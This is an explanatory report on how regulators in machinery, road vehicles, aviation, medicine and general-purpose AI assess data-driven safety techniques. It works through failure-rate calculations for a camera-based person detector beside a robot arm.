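# Evaluating data-driven safety techniques for regulatory approval

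## What a data-driven safety technique is and what counts as evidence for it

A data-driven safety technique is a method that people rely on to prevent or limit harm and that engineers derive from data instead of writing as explicit rules. Examples include a camera system that stops a robot when a worker comes near, a program that flags the likely errors of a medical model, and a filter that blocks dangerous requests to a chatbot. Most such techniques use machine learning, in which a training procedure adjusts a model's numerical parameters until its outputs match a large set of examples. Manufacturers use machine learning where explicit rules fail. For example, nobody has managed to define what a person looks like in terms of pixels, but a model trained on enough labelled photographs can find most of the people in a new one.

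Regulators in several industries now have to decide when a data-driven safety technique can support a claim that a product is safe. They depend on proofs, tests, simulations, trials and records from use, because they cannot decide this by reading the program.

### Claims, criteria and assurance

No system is perfectly safe. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and a safe system as one whose risk is below the level society tolerates in that context. Society tolerates a different level of risk for an airliner than for the same aircraft in military service.

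A *safety claim* is a true-or-false statement that a system is safe enough in a stated respect, use and setting. "The detector is safe" does not qualify, because no observation would clearly refute it. The *acceptance criterion* is the level of performance or risk at which the claim counts as met. Developers have to set it before testing, because a criterion chosen afterward can be made to fit the results. The *operating domain* is the set of conditions (places, users, weather, inputs) in which the system is meant to work and for which its evidence is valid.

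The standard definition of *assurance* comes from the 2019 edition of ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering — Systems and software assurance — Part 1*, which defines it as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". Confidence is justified when it is no greater than the evidence and reasoning warrant. The words "will be" matter because a passed test only shows how the robot behaved in the past, and the people who work beside it care about how it will behave next year. Under the same standard, a claim limits both the value of some property and the uncertainty about that value, so "fewer than one failure in 100,000 hours" is incomplete without a stated level of confidence.

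*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) contains a formula that ties these terms together. Let M be the learned model and i an input, such as a camera image. A(i) stands for the assumptions about the operating domain, and G(i, M(i)) for what the output must guarantee. The system is acceptably safe if

P( G(i, M(i)) is false, given that A(i) is true ) ≤ the acceptable failure rate,

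where the probability runs over inputs as they really occur in use. Nobody knows that distribution exactly. A test gives a failure rate on a chosen sample, usually with every item counted equally, and most of the work of assurance lies in arguing from this measured rate to the actual one.

### Three roles that need different evidence

A learned component can *perform the safety function itself*, as a person detector beside a robot arm does. Every worker who enters the robot's work area depends on the detector, even when the robot is working as designed. The evidence has to establish how often the detector fails per entry under the conditions of use.

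A learned component can also *guard another system*, as when a runtime monitor watches a model and triggers a safe response to a suspected error. Harm then requires two failures at once:

P(harm) = P(system errs) × P(guard misses the error, given that the system errs).

Suppose the system errs in one case in 1,000 and the guard misses 1 percent of errors. Harm follows in one case in 100,000. But if both components learned from similar images, both may fail in fog, and the guard may miss half of the system's errors. Harm then follows in one case in 2,000, fifty times as often. A guard's average accuracy is therefore weak evidence, and testers need to measure how well it catches the errors that the guarded system actually makes.

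Finally, a learned component can *produce evidence about another system*. Examples are a simulator that generates traffic for testing a car and a language model that grades another model's answers. Neither acts on the hazard directly, but their mistakes can let an unsafe system pass. If a grader misses one failure in five and reports no false ones, a system with a measured failure rate of 0.8 percent actually fails 1 percent of the time. Evidence for such a tool has to come from comparing its results with physical tests or careful human verdicts, with most attention to errors that make the tested system look safer than it is.

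These roles only partly match the three uses of AI in ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). One use is AI inside a safety-related function. This covers the person detector and, where safety depends on it, a learned guard, although the two need different tests. Another use is nearly the reverse of a learned guard, with a conventional safety function protecting people from equipment that AI controls. If a light barrier cuts the power to an AI-steered robot, the safety claim depends on the barrier, and the learned controller is not a safety technique. The remaining use is AI as a tool to design and develop safety functions. This is close to producing evidence, and the planned successor, TS 22440, comes closer because its scope includes the words "design, develop and verify". Part 3 of TS 22440, a volume of worked examples, was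 still a committee draft in April 2026.

ISO/IEC also grade how much depends on the AI. At usage level A1, the AI is part of the safety system and can make automated decisions. At A2, it is part of the safety system but cannot make such decisions, for instance because it only diagnoses faults. B1 and B2 apply to AI tools that engineers use during development. At level C, the AI affects the safety function only indirectly, and at level D, engineers have isolated it so that it has no effect. The person detector is at A1, the most demanding level. Level C includes AI that further reduces risk in a system whose risk is already acceptable, and a developer can reasonably deploy such AI with weaker evidence.

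### Why conventional software assurance does not carry over

Engineers of conventional safety software write down requirements, trace each one to the code that implements it, and test each one. The controller of a light barrier, for example, might be required to cut the motor's power within 50 milliseconds of a broken beam. A reviewer finds the lines of code that do this, checks that no other line can interfere, and confirms the timing with tests. A few tests are enough because the reviewer can see that the code handles all broken beams the same way.

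The first difficulty with a learned detector is writing an exact requirement. "Detect every person" is incomplete without a definition of a person that a programmer could implement, and nobody can write one. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, call this a paradox because machine learning is most useful where an exact specification is impossible. They describe the training data as taking the place of the specification. The National Academies point out that such a specification is always incomplete because no one can collect every possible combination of inputs. ISO/IEC list the "non-existence of an a priori specification" first among their verification problems.

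Tracing also fails, because no single parameter of a neural network implements the rule about crouching workers. The behaviour comes from many parameters together, so retraining to fix the crouching cases can change the results for people who stand upright.

Testing is still possible, but it provides weaker evidence. A correct result on one image carries over to the next only if the model responds smoothly, so that an input between two training examples gets a response between theirs. The National Academies note that safety depends on this assumption, which some learning algorithms satisfy poorly. A model can also be right for the wrong reason. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background, and a test set full of bears in snow would not have revealed this.

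Existing safety standards set no failure probabilities for software, because software does not wear out at random and always gives the same output for the same input and state. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, accept that this also holds for learned components but still argue for a probability target. Faults very probably remain in a learned component after development. Which inputs it receives in operation is random, and statistical methods can estimate how often those inputs will activate the faults.

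Engineers of data-driven systems still identify hazards, rate their risks, set requirements for the whole system and keep the testers separate from the developers. For the learned part, the National Academies recommend specifying how many examples the data must contain and along which dimensions they must vary, instead of specifying the function. They also recommend dividing the operating domain into scenarios, each with its own error target, so that good results in common situations cannot hide bad results in rare ones. However, they judge that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because the underlying statistics give little weight to rare events.

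### Missed detections, false alarms and distribution shift

A *missed detection* occurs when a person is in the danger zone and the system does not respond. It is a dangerous failure, meaning one that leaves people exposed to the hazard. A late response also counts. The IEC's draft *Safety of machinery* (2026), which covers sensors that protect people, defines a "failure to danger" as any failure that prevents the safety function from working within its stated response time.

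A *false alarm* occurs when the system mistakes an object, such as a coat on a hook, for a person and stops the robot. Nobody gets hurt, but production halts, and workers who face twenty needless stops a day have a motive to switch the detector off. Developers can usually adjust a threshold to get fewer misses but more false alarms, or the reverse. A detector that reports a person in every image never misses anyone but is useless, so a miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

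*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data developers used to build or test a model and the data it receives in use. It can arise because the training data had gaps, because they came from a simulator, or because the mix of cases changed. The last cause is easy to overlook because it doesn't require any new kind of case. For example, a detector in a factory might miss 20 percent of crouching people and 0.1 percent of upright ones. If one person in 100 crouches, it misses about 0.3 percent of people overall. If the factory then moves a supply shelf to floor level and one person in ten crouches, it misses about 2.1 percent, even though the software and cameras are unchanged.

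Inputs can also fall outside the operating domain altogether. Kläs and colleagues make the worst-case assumption there, that the component always fails, because no one can test an unlimited outside world representatively. Their bound on the total failure probability is

p(failure) ≤ p(failure inside the domain) × (1 − p(outside)) + p(outside).

No one can claim a failure rate lower than the share of inputs from outside the domain, however well the tests go.

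### The example: a person detector beside a robot arm

The calculations in later sections use one simple system. A camera-based detector watches a work cell containing a robot arm, and people enter the cell 10 times an hour. When someone enters, the detector must stop the arm. The set-up follows the one that Kurzidem and colleagues built in their laboratory, and it borrows their limit of fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour and their maximum walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. The half-second response time and the confidence level are illustrative choices. The safety claim reads:

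> When a worker enters the cell while the arm is moving, the detector commands a stop within 0.5 seconds. It fails to do so fewer than 10⁻⁵ times per hour of operation, at 95 percent confidence, for adults walking at up to 1.6 metres per second, in the lighting, clothing, postures and floor layout listed in the operating domain.

The limit is one failure in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years of continuous operation. At 10 entries an hour, that allows one miss per million entries. The claim does not cover the arm's brakes. A miss may not cause a collision, because the arm may be on the far side of the cell.

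Kurzidem and colleagues' results show how far a raw detector can be from such a target. Their test set held 2,520 frames with 7,532 labelled persons, and the detector missed 1,897 of them, or 25 percent. They deliberately filled the set with hard cases, so the figure does not estimate the miss rate in ordinary conditions. They then calculated that if the system combined nine consecutive frames and failed only when it missed the person in all nine, its failure probability would be 0.2518⁹, or about 4 × 10⁻⁶, which is below 10⁻⁵.

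That calculation compares a probability per group of frames with a limit per hour. With 10 entries an hour, the limit for each entry is 10⁻⁶, which requires eleven frames by the same arithmetic. At 30 frames per second, these take more than a third of a second, in which a worker walks almost 60 centimetres. A larger problem, as Kurzidem and colleagues state, is that the multiplication holds only if misses in successive frames are independent. Their detector had trouble with people hidden behind a box they were carrying, people bending to tie a shoe, and people in unusual clothing such as a fire suit. A worker behind a box in one frame is still behind it in the next, so the misses are not independent. If the detector misses just one entry in 1,000 throughout for such a reason, the cell has a dangerous failure every 100 hours, a thousand times the limit. To counter this, they mounted three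 cameras at different angles and added a conventional motion detector, though a motion detector has little to detect when a worker keeps still.

A sceptical inspector would want answers to questions like these:

- Who counts as a person? Does the claim cover someone kneeling, someone in a wheelchair, or an arm reaching in?
- When does the half-second start, and does it include the camera's own delay?
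- Who counted the 10 entries an hour, and on which shifts?
- Where did the test images come from, who labelled them, and did any of the same people or rooms appear in the training data?
- Did the testers count thirty frames of one entry as thirty tests?
- What does the arm do when the lens is dirty, the lights fail or a cable comes loose?
- How often does the arm stop for nothing, and can the workers override it?
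- How would anyone notice that the cell had drifted out of the operating domain? If one entry in 100,000 falls outside it, the worst-case rule already puts the miss rate at ten times the limit.
- What has changed since the test: the software, the uniforms, the position of the shelves?

The kinds of evidence differ in which of these questions they can settle.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | For the person detector |
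|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Does a precisely stated property hold for every input in a defined set? | Can slight camera noise make a detected person disappear from any of these images? |
| Statistical test | How often does the technique fail on inputs like those in the sample? | How many entries in a million would it miss? |
| Simulation | What happens in situations too rare or too dangerous to stage? | Does the arm stop when a worker trips and falls into the cell? |
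| Experiment on a monitor | Does the monitor catch the errors that the watched model really makes? | Does a second program flag the images in which the detector misses someone? |
| Adversarial test | Can a determined tester cause a failure, and with how much effort? | Which clothes or postures hide a worker? |
| Trial in real use | Do people come to less harm with the technique than without it? | Do workers suffer fewer injuries than in cells with light barriers? |
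| Field records | Does the claim still hold after deployment? | Have misses become more common since the shelves moved? |

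## What regulators require for machines, vehicles, aircraft and medical devices

Before a factory can rely on the person detector, the detector's manufacturer has to satisfy the law. Sectors differ in the legal test, who decides whether it is met, the documents required and the duties that continue after approval. Machinery engineers work with numerical limits on dangerous failures. Under the United Nations' new rules for driverless vehicles, manufacturers submit a documented argument for safety. Aviation authorities are still drafting their requirements for machine learning, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adjusts its requirements to the risk of each use.

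### Machinery

In EU machinery law, legislators set general safety objectives in a regulation, and European standards bodies work out the technical detail in *harmonised standards*, which they write at the request of the European Commission. Manufacturers do not have to follow these standards. If they do, authorities assume that the product meets the legal requirements that the standard covers, which is called a *presumption of conformity*. Manufacturers who do not follow the standards have to show in another way that their product meets those requirements.

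Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025) analyses what the regulation means for an AI person detector. The manufacturer must consider every foreseeable risk of the machine, including risks from embedded AI, and meet the health and safety requirements in Annex III. It must then complete a *conformity assessment*, which establishes that the product meets the legal requirements. The manufacturer can do this alone for most machines, but for certain listed products it needs a *notified body*, an organisation that an EU state has designated to examine products before they go on sale. Its examination of a design is called an EU type-examination.

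Part A of the list in Annex I covers products that always need a notified body, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Manufacturers of Part B products, such as devices that detect people, can avoid using a notified body if they apply a harmonised standard that covers the product.

"Self-evolving" has no official definition. Wolny and colleagues, most of whom work for German public authorities, read it narrowly, as covering only systems that keep learning after they enter the market. Under this reading, a detector whose parameters the manufacturer freezes after training would fall outside Part A. The working definition in the Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* is much broader and covers any software that uses machine learning and operates on generalisations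 from data, whether it is trained before or during use.

The wording supports the narrow reading, since a frozen model does not evolve by itself, but the rule's purpose supports the broad one. The Danish institute attributes the strict treatment to data dependency, opacity and autonomy, and a frozen neural network is as dependent on its data and as hard to inspect as one that keeps learning. A frozen detector's miss rate can also change in use, as it did when the factory in the earlier example moved a shelf. The institute has a commercial interest in the question, because its certification body is a notified body that sells these examinations.

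Until a harmonised standard covers AI person detection, the manufacturer needs a notified body under either reading. After that, the narrow reading would let the manufacturer assess its own detector. The dispute also affects record-keeping. Under Annex III, manufacturers must equip machinery with a log of safety-software versions that goes back five years. For machinery with self-evolving behaviour, they must also make it possible to record the data behind safety-related decisions and keep that data for one year.

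The Machinery Regulation contains no maximum failure rate. Engineers take their numbers from standards, chiefly IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety (the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly). It has four *safety integrity levels*, or SILs. For a safety function that operates often or continuously, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. At 10 entries an hour, the ranges translate into these limits for the person detector:

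| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Misses allowed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | fewer than 1 in a million entries |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | fewer than 1 in 10 million entries |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | fewer than 1 in 100 million entries |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | fewer than 1 in a billion entries |

The detector's limit of 10⁻⁵ is therefore the upper edge of SIL 1, the least demanding level. ISO 13849, a standard specific to machinery, has a similar scale of performance levels from a to e, and its level d covers the same range as SIL 2.

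The right-hand column is an extrapolation, however, because engineers calculate these rates for random hardware failures such as a dead sensor. For software, IEC 61508 prescribes development methods that get stricter at higher levels. Failing to detect a worker in a fire suit is neither a hardware failure nor a programming mistake in the usual sense, so a camera system could have reliable electronics and a well-documented development process and still miss that worker every time.

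In April 2025 Invanta announced that its camera sensor had achieved SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European edition of the standard. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) describes it as the first camera sensor of its kind with such a certificate. When the sensor detects a person in a critical zone, it stops the machine, prevents it from starting or warns the operator. The announcement contains no miss rate, no false-alarm rate, no description of the lighting, clothing or postures for which the certificate is valid, and no account of how the certifier assessed the learned part. The certificate does not extend to SIL 2, and the founder said that the company was working on higher levels. Invanta presents the certified line, NeuraSafe, as the choice where strict safety standards apply, and a cheaper line, NeuraSmart, as a complement for tasks such as detecting protective equipment. A certificate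 of conformity with EN 61508 also differs from an EU type-examination under the Machinery Regulation, which did not yet apply at the time of the announcement.

The planned specification ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to fill part of this gap. Its worked examples were still in draft in April 2026. Its publication would not by itself give manufacturers a presumption of conformity, because an international technical specification is not a European harmonised standard.

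Wolny and colleagues see a more basic problem, which is that EU legislators have never explained why a product that meets all their requirements is safe, and the requests to the standards bodies do not state how detailed the standards have to be. They recommend that machine builders write a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Machine builders rarely write safety cases, and neither IEC 61508 nor the drafts of TS 22440 provide for them. Wolny and colleagues concede that the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak and that nobody has published a detailed one for AI in machinery. They also warn that a manufacturer who follows all the available guidance may still fail to convince a notified body.

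### The EU AI Act's high-risk duties

The AI Act is a general EU law that applies alongside the rules for particular products. Providers of *high-risk* systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of their data, keep documentation and records, inform users, enable human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act sets no numerical threshold for any of these duties. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties.

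An AI system in a regulated product is high-risk if the product must undergo third-party conformity assessment and the system is either a safety component or the product itself. In guidance that predates the 2026 amendments, the European Commission's machinery example is computer vision that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop, which closely matches the person detector. Supervising another safety component also counts as a safety function, so a runtime monitor can be a safety component. A system with no safety purpose can also be a safety component if its malfunction endangers people. For example, a carmaker may offer lane assistance for comfort, but a sudden wrong steering movement can cause a crash.

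The requirement for third-party assessment made the risk category of a detector used in machinery depend on whether a harmonised standard existed. Wolny and colleagues point out that a frozen detector could be high-risk before there was a standard and move to a category with lighter duties afterwards, even though its miss rate had not changed.

The EU then changed both the timetable and the treatment of machinery in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament adopted it, and the Council followed on 29 June 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. It entered into force on 27 July. High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For AI embedded in products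 already covered by EU safety law, they apply from 2 August 2028.

The delay is partly meant to ensure that companies have the necessary standards and guidelines before the duties begin, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for harmonised standards on risk management, data quality, robustness, human oversight and other topics in the Act. Until those standards are in place, a provider has no presumption of conformity to rely on.

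Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, explain that the amendment treated machinery differently, removing it and its AI safety components from the high-risk duties that apply directly. The Commission has until August 2028 to write AI-specific safeguards into the Machinery Regulation instead. In their example, a forklift's AI braking system fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes, and because there is no record, nobody can establish whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani object that a voluntary standard cannot replace a legal right to protection. They also warn that narrowing the term "safety component" further could exclude systems such as AI-supported braking.

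Their concern is justified for duties such as data governance, which may not be legally binding for machinery until 2028. It is less justified for safety in general, because the Machinery Regulation's own requirements apply from January 2027 and, under the broad reading of "self-evolving", a notified body will examine the forklift's braking system before it goes on sale.

### Road vehicles

On 24 June 2026, the UN Economic Commission for Europe's (UNECE) World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. These systems handle all the steering, braking, accelerating and signalling. The forum adopted two texts because countries admit vehicles to the road in different ways. The new UN Regulation applies in countries that use type approval, where an authority approves a vehicle model before sale. The Global Technical Regulation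 is open to countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

Manufacturers must show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* adds that the system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, though neither criterion is numerical. According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the rules rely more on a safety management system, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods with pass marks.

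The safety management system is the company's own set of procedures for finding hazards, deciding what to do about them and controlling changes. Auditors check it throughout the product's life. In the safety case, the manufacturer argues that this particular driving system can safely perform the whole driving task. The evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and public roads, as UNECE's *ADS* (2026) sets out for the Global Technical Regulation. Manufacturers who use simulation must also show that their virtual tools are credible. After approval, they must monitor the vehicles continuously and report on their performance. Each vehicle must also carry a device that records safety-relevant data.

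A safety case can address the hazards of one particular design, and monitoring in service can reveal hazards that nobody anticipated. A fixed test would be easier to apply, but if a manufacturer knows that the test consists of, say, twenty manoeuvres on a track, it can train its system to pass them, even though they are a tiny sample of what happens on a road.

The drawback is that much depends on judgement, as in the comparison with a competent driver. Suppose that drunk and distracted drivers cause 40 percent of crashes while covering 5 percent of the distance. The remaining drivers then have a crash rate 37 percent below the average, so a system that only matches the average human record would fail the test. An authority has to decide which drivers count as competent, and on which roads, before it can apply the test.

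During drafting, an expert from Sentient Futures proposed defining "other road user" to include animals. Others asked whether a driving system would then have to respond to insects. The group postponed the question, noting that the draft already listed animal behaviours that a system may encounter. A separate document on guidance and interpretation is in preparation.

Authorities may also differ in how well they can judge a safety case. Switzerland asked whether the rules on the competence of approval authorities also apply to countries that receive an approved vehicle, and the United Kingdom answered that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. A receiving country therefore depends on the skill of the approving country's reviewers. China has announced a national regulation that is based on the global text but adds more detailed provisions, which may leave less room for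 judgement there.

### Aviation

Aviation has the strictest numerical targets of the sectors discussed here. For large aeroplanes, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects a catastrophic failure condition of the aircraft to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, whatever combination of equipment causes it. Software developers follow a more rigorous process when an error would have more severe consequences.

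Developers cannot trace requirements through a learned component as they do through ordinary code, so EASA proposes a process called *learning assurance*. EASA described the process in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. One of the paper's use cases is a visual landing guidance system. A simplified version, a camera that locates the runway for the pilots, can illustrate the steps.

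The developer begins with requirements that state what the camera must do, how accurately, and in which operating domain (the runway types, approach angles and visibility). These requirements must follow from the aircraft's safety assessment. The accuracy requirement is far stricter if a wrong position could lead the pilots to fly into the ground than if the camera only confirms another instrument.

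The images in the data set must also cover the whole operating domain in suitable proportions, and the developer must control how people collect, select and label them. For example, a set with thousands of pictures of snow-covered runways is still incomplete if those runways are all at two airports.

During training, the developer has to make the model flexible enough to learn real patterns, but not so flexible that it memorises its training images and does badly on new ones. The developer also records which version of the data and settings produced each model, because without this record nobody could connect a later test result to the model in the aircraft.

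In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for verification evidence, beyond a good average score, that performance carries over to new inputs from the operating domain (generalisation) and holds up under disturbances (robustness). Tests should include normal, abnormal and borderline conditions, and the results have to be traceable to the original requirements and the aircraft's safety assessment. After approval, the operator must be able to detect declining performance, shifts in the data, misuse and cyber threats.

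EASA also scales its expectations to the AI's role. At level 0, the AI gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. At level 1 it assists a person, at level 2 it makes decisions or acts under human oversight, and at level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. A person in the loop does not automatically make a system safe. For example, a pilot who has two seconds to notice a wrong runway position offers little protection. EASA asks whether the expected human role is realistic.

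All of this is still guidance or proposal. The 2024 concept paper is not definitive, although applicants can use it until binding rules exist. EASA published a third issue on 3 June 2026, also as a proposal. The first step toward formal requirements is Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 of 10 November 2025, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA wrote them in response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements and intends to extend the framework to other aviation domains later. EASA's overview for the September 2026 conference lists this notice but no second one. Some applicants have responded to the high standards by moving away from machine learning and toward AI that uses explicit knowledge and rules.

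Software tools that engineers use on the ground may also need qualification, which is a formal demonstration that a tool is fit for its use. If a developer relies on an AI tool to label the runway images, for example, EASA requires qualification to a level that matches the risk, unless people independently check every label. This rule covers many of the learned components that produce evidence about other systems.

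In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says it wants to work within existing certification rules, proceed in small steps and start with uses where the safety risk is low. It also separates *learned* AI, which developers freeze before use, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing in operation. Assurance for learned AI can take place before deployment, while learning AI would need some form of continuing assurance. The two readings of the Machinery Regulation differ over the same distinction, but the FAA drew it explicitly.

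### Medicines and medical devices

The FDA has separate guidance for AI models used to support decisions about drugs and for AI software that is itself a medical device.

FDA's draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers drugs. It sets out a seven-step procedure for establishing a model's *credibility*, which means evidence-based trust in its performance for a particular use. The FDA took the basic ideas from an engineering standard for physics-based simulations of medical devices. The draft's main example is a hypothetical Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, all participants stayed in hospital for 24 hours after each dose. The *sponsor*, the company responsible for the trial, now wants to use a model to identify participants who can safely go home.

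1. The sponsor defines the question: which participants have such a low risk that they do not need monitoring in hospital?
2. It defines the context of use. The model predicts each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and nothing else enters into the decision.
3. It assesses the model risk, which combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequences of a wrong decision. The influence is high because the model decides alone. The consequences are also high, because a participant could have the reaction at home without proper treatment. The model risk is therefore high.
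4. It plans how to establish credibility, with more rigour and detail for a higher model risk.
5. It carries out the plan.
6. It reports the results and any deviations from the plan.
7. The sponsor and the FDA judge whether the model is adequate for this use.

The FDA works through the Drug A example only up to step 3, but its general recommendations indicate how the example would continue. In step 4, the sponsor would describe the model, its data and its training, and explain how it will test the model on independent data, such as data from a different trial. The earlier trials are unusually useful for this because the staff observed every participant for 24 hours and know who had the reaction.

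Suppose that 30 of the 1,000 participants in the test set had the reaction, and that the model would have sent 600 participants home, none of them among the 30. The FDA asks for a confidence interval with every performance estimate, and with only 30 cases the interval is wide. Even with no misses in the test, the model could miss up to 9.5 percent of reactions, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, about one in 210 of the participants it sends home would have a life-threatening reaction at home. The acceptance criterion determines whether that risk is tolerable. The FDA wants stricter criteria for riskier models but sets no figure, so the sponsor has to propose one and discuss it with the agency early.

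If the evidence is insufficient in step 7, the sponsor can reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence, such as a blood test some hours after the dose. It can also test more rigorously or add training data, introduce controls such as a nurse who calls each participant at home, or choose another modelling approach. Otherwise it has to revise or abandon this use of the model. If a doctor makes the final decision, the sponsor should test the doctor and the model together.

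The FDA's second example shows how an independent check lowers the model risk. A camera system inspects the fill level of every vial of Drug B, an injectable. Wrong volumes can lead to medication errors, so the consequences are high. But because the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from each batch, the FDA rates the model's influence as low and the overall risk as medium.

There is some reason to doubt that rating. A sample reveals a fault that affects the whole batch, but it can easily miss scattered errors. If one vial in 1,000 is underfilled and the manufacturer measures 20, it has only a 2 percent chance of finding one. The camera is practically the only check for scattered errors. EASA's rule for tools is stricter on this point, because it waives qualification only where someone has fully verified the output.

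For models that remain in use, as in drug manufacturing, the FDA also expects manufacturers to monitor performance, define in advance what will trigger a new test, and report changes that affect the model's performance. This guidance was still a draft in February 2026 and would not be binding even in final form (Davies, 2026, *The FDA*). In July, the FDA's drug centre added to its plans a further document on software assurance for AI in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*).

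The manufacturer of a medical device in the highest risk class needs premarket approval and has to provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Many other devices go through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The De Novo procedure is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that it can be hard for developers to determine whether software counts as a device, and that one relevant factor is whether a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation.

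Machine learning is poorly suited to a system of one-time approvals because developers want to retrain their models. The FDA therefore lets a manufacturer include a *predetermined change control plan* in its original application, describing which changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what effects they may have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, the maker of a program that finds collapsed lungs on X-rays might plan to retrain it for new scanner models and to release an update only if it misses no more cases than before on a fixed test set. Extending the program to children would fall outside that plan and need a new submission. The FDA's final guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It covers all three application routes, labelling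 and quality systems, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

Under such a plan, the FDA approves a test procedure and an acceptance criterion before anyone has built the model to be tested. This works only if the test set stays representative and developers do not adapt their models to it over many updates.

The FDA's broader guidance on AI devices, which covers marketing submissions and management throughout a device's life, has been in draft since January 2025. The agency has made finishing it a priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. It also plans a first draft of guidance on generative AI. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments on how to assess them before and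 after approval. One option under consideration is to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Patients would get new devices sooner, but the first patients to use them would face risks that a longer trial might have revealed.

### The requirements side by side

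| Sector | Legal test | Who decides | What the applicant submits | Numerical threshold | What happens after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery (EU) | Health and safety requirements of the Machinery Regulation | The manufacturer, or a notified body for listed products | Risk assessment and technical documentation | None in the law; hourly failure rates in standards | Software logs; decision records for self-evolving machinery; further AI duties due by August 2028 |
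| Road vehicles (UN) | No unreasonable risk; at least as good as a competent human driver | An approval authority, or the manufacturer where it certifies itself | Safety management system, safety case, results from simulation, track and road | None | Continuous monitoring and reporting; data recorder in each vehicle |
| Aviation (EU, AI rules proposed) | The existing level of aviation safety | EASA or a national authority | Safety assessment and learning-assurance evidence | About 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic failure condition; none for the learned component | Monitoring for declining performance, data drift and incidents |
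| Drugs (US, draft guidance) | Model credible enough for its use and risk | FDA | Credibility plan and report, submitted or held for inspection | None; the sponsor proposes criteria | Monitoring and retesting where the model stays in use |
| Medical devices (US) | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, or substantial equivalence | FDA | Marketing application, with a change plan if desired | No general figure | Changes within the accepted plan; new submission for others |

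None of these regimes sets a general limit on how often a learned component may err. Applicants have to derive one from the limit for the whole system, using assumptions about how the system will be used. The person detector is allowed to miss one entry in a million because the manufacturer assumed 10 entries an hour. In a busier factory with 100 entries an hour, the same detector would cause ten times as many dangerous failures and exceed the SIL 1 range, even though its test results would be the same. A reviewer therefore has to check the assumed number of entries per hour as carefully as the miss rate.

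## What regulators require for general-purpose AI models

A person detector has one task in one workplace, so its manufacturer can derive a tolerable miss rate from the number of entries per hour. A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can do many tasks for millions of users, some of whom want to cause harm. Nobody can list all its uses or count the occasions on which it might fail, so regulators leave much of the judgement to developers and require them to explain it. The European Union has the most detailed rules.

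### The AI Act's duties and the Code of Practice

Under the EU's AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Stricter duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, meaning risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and can spread widely through society. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

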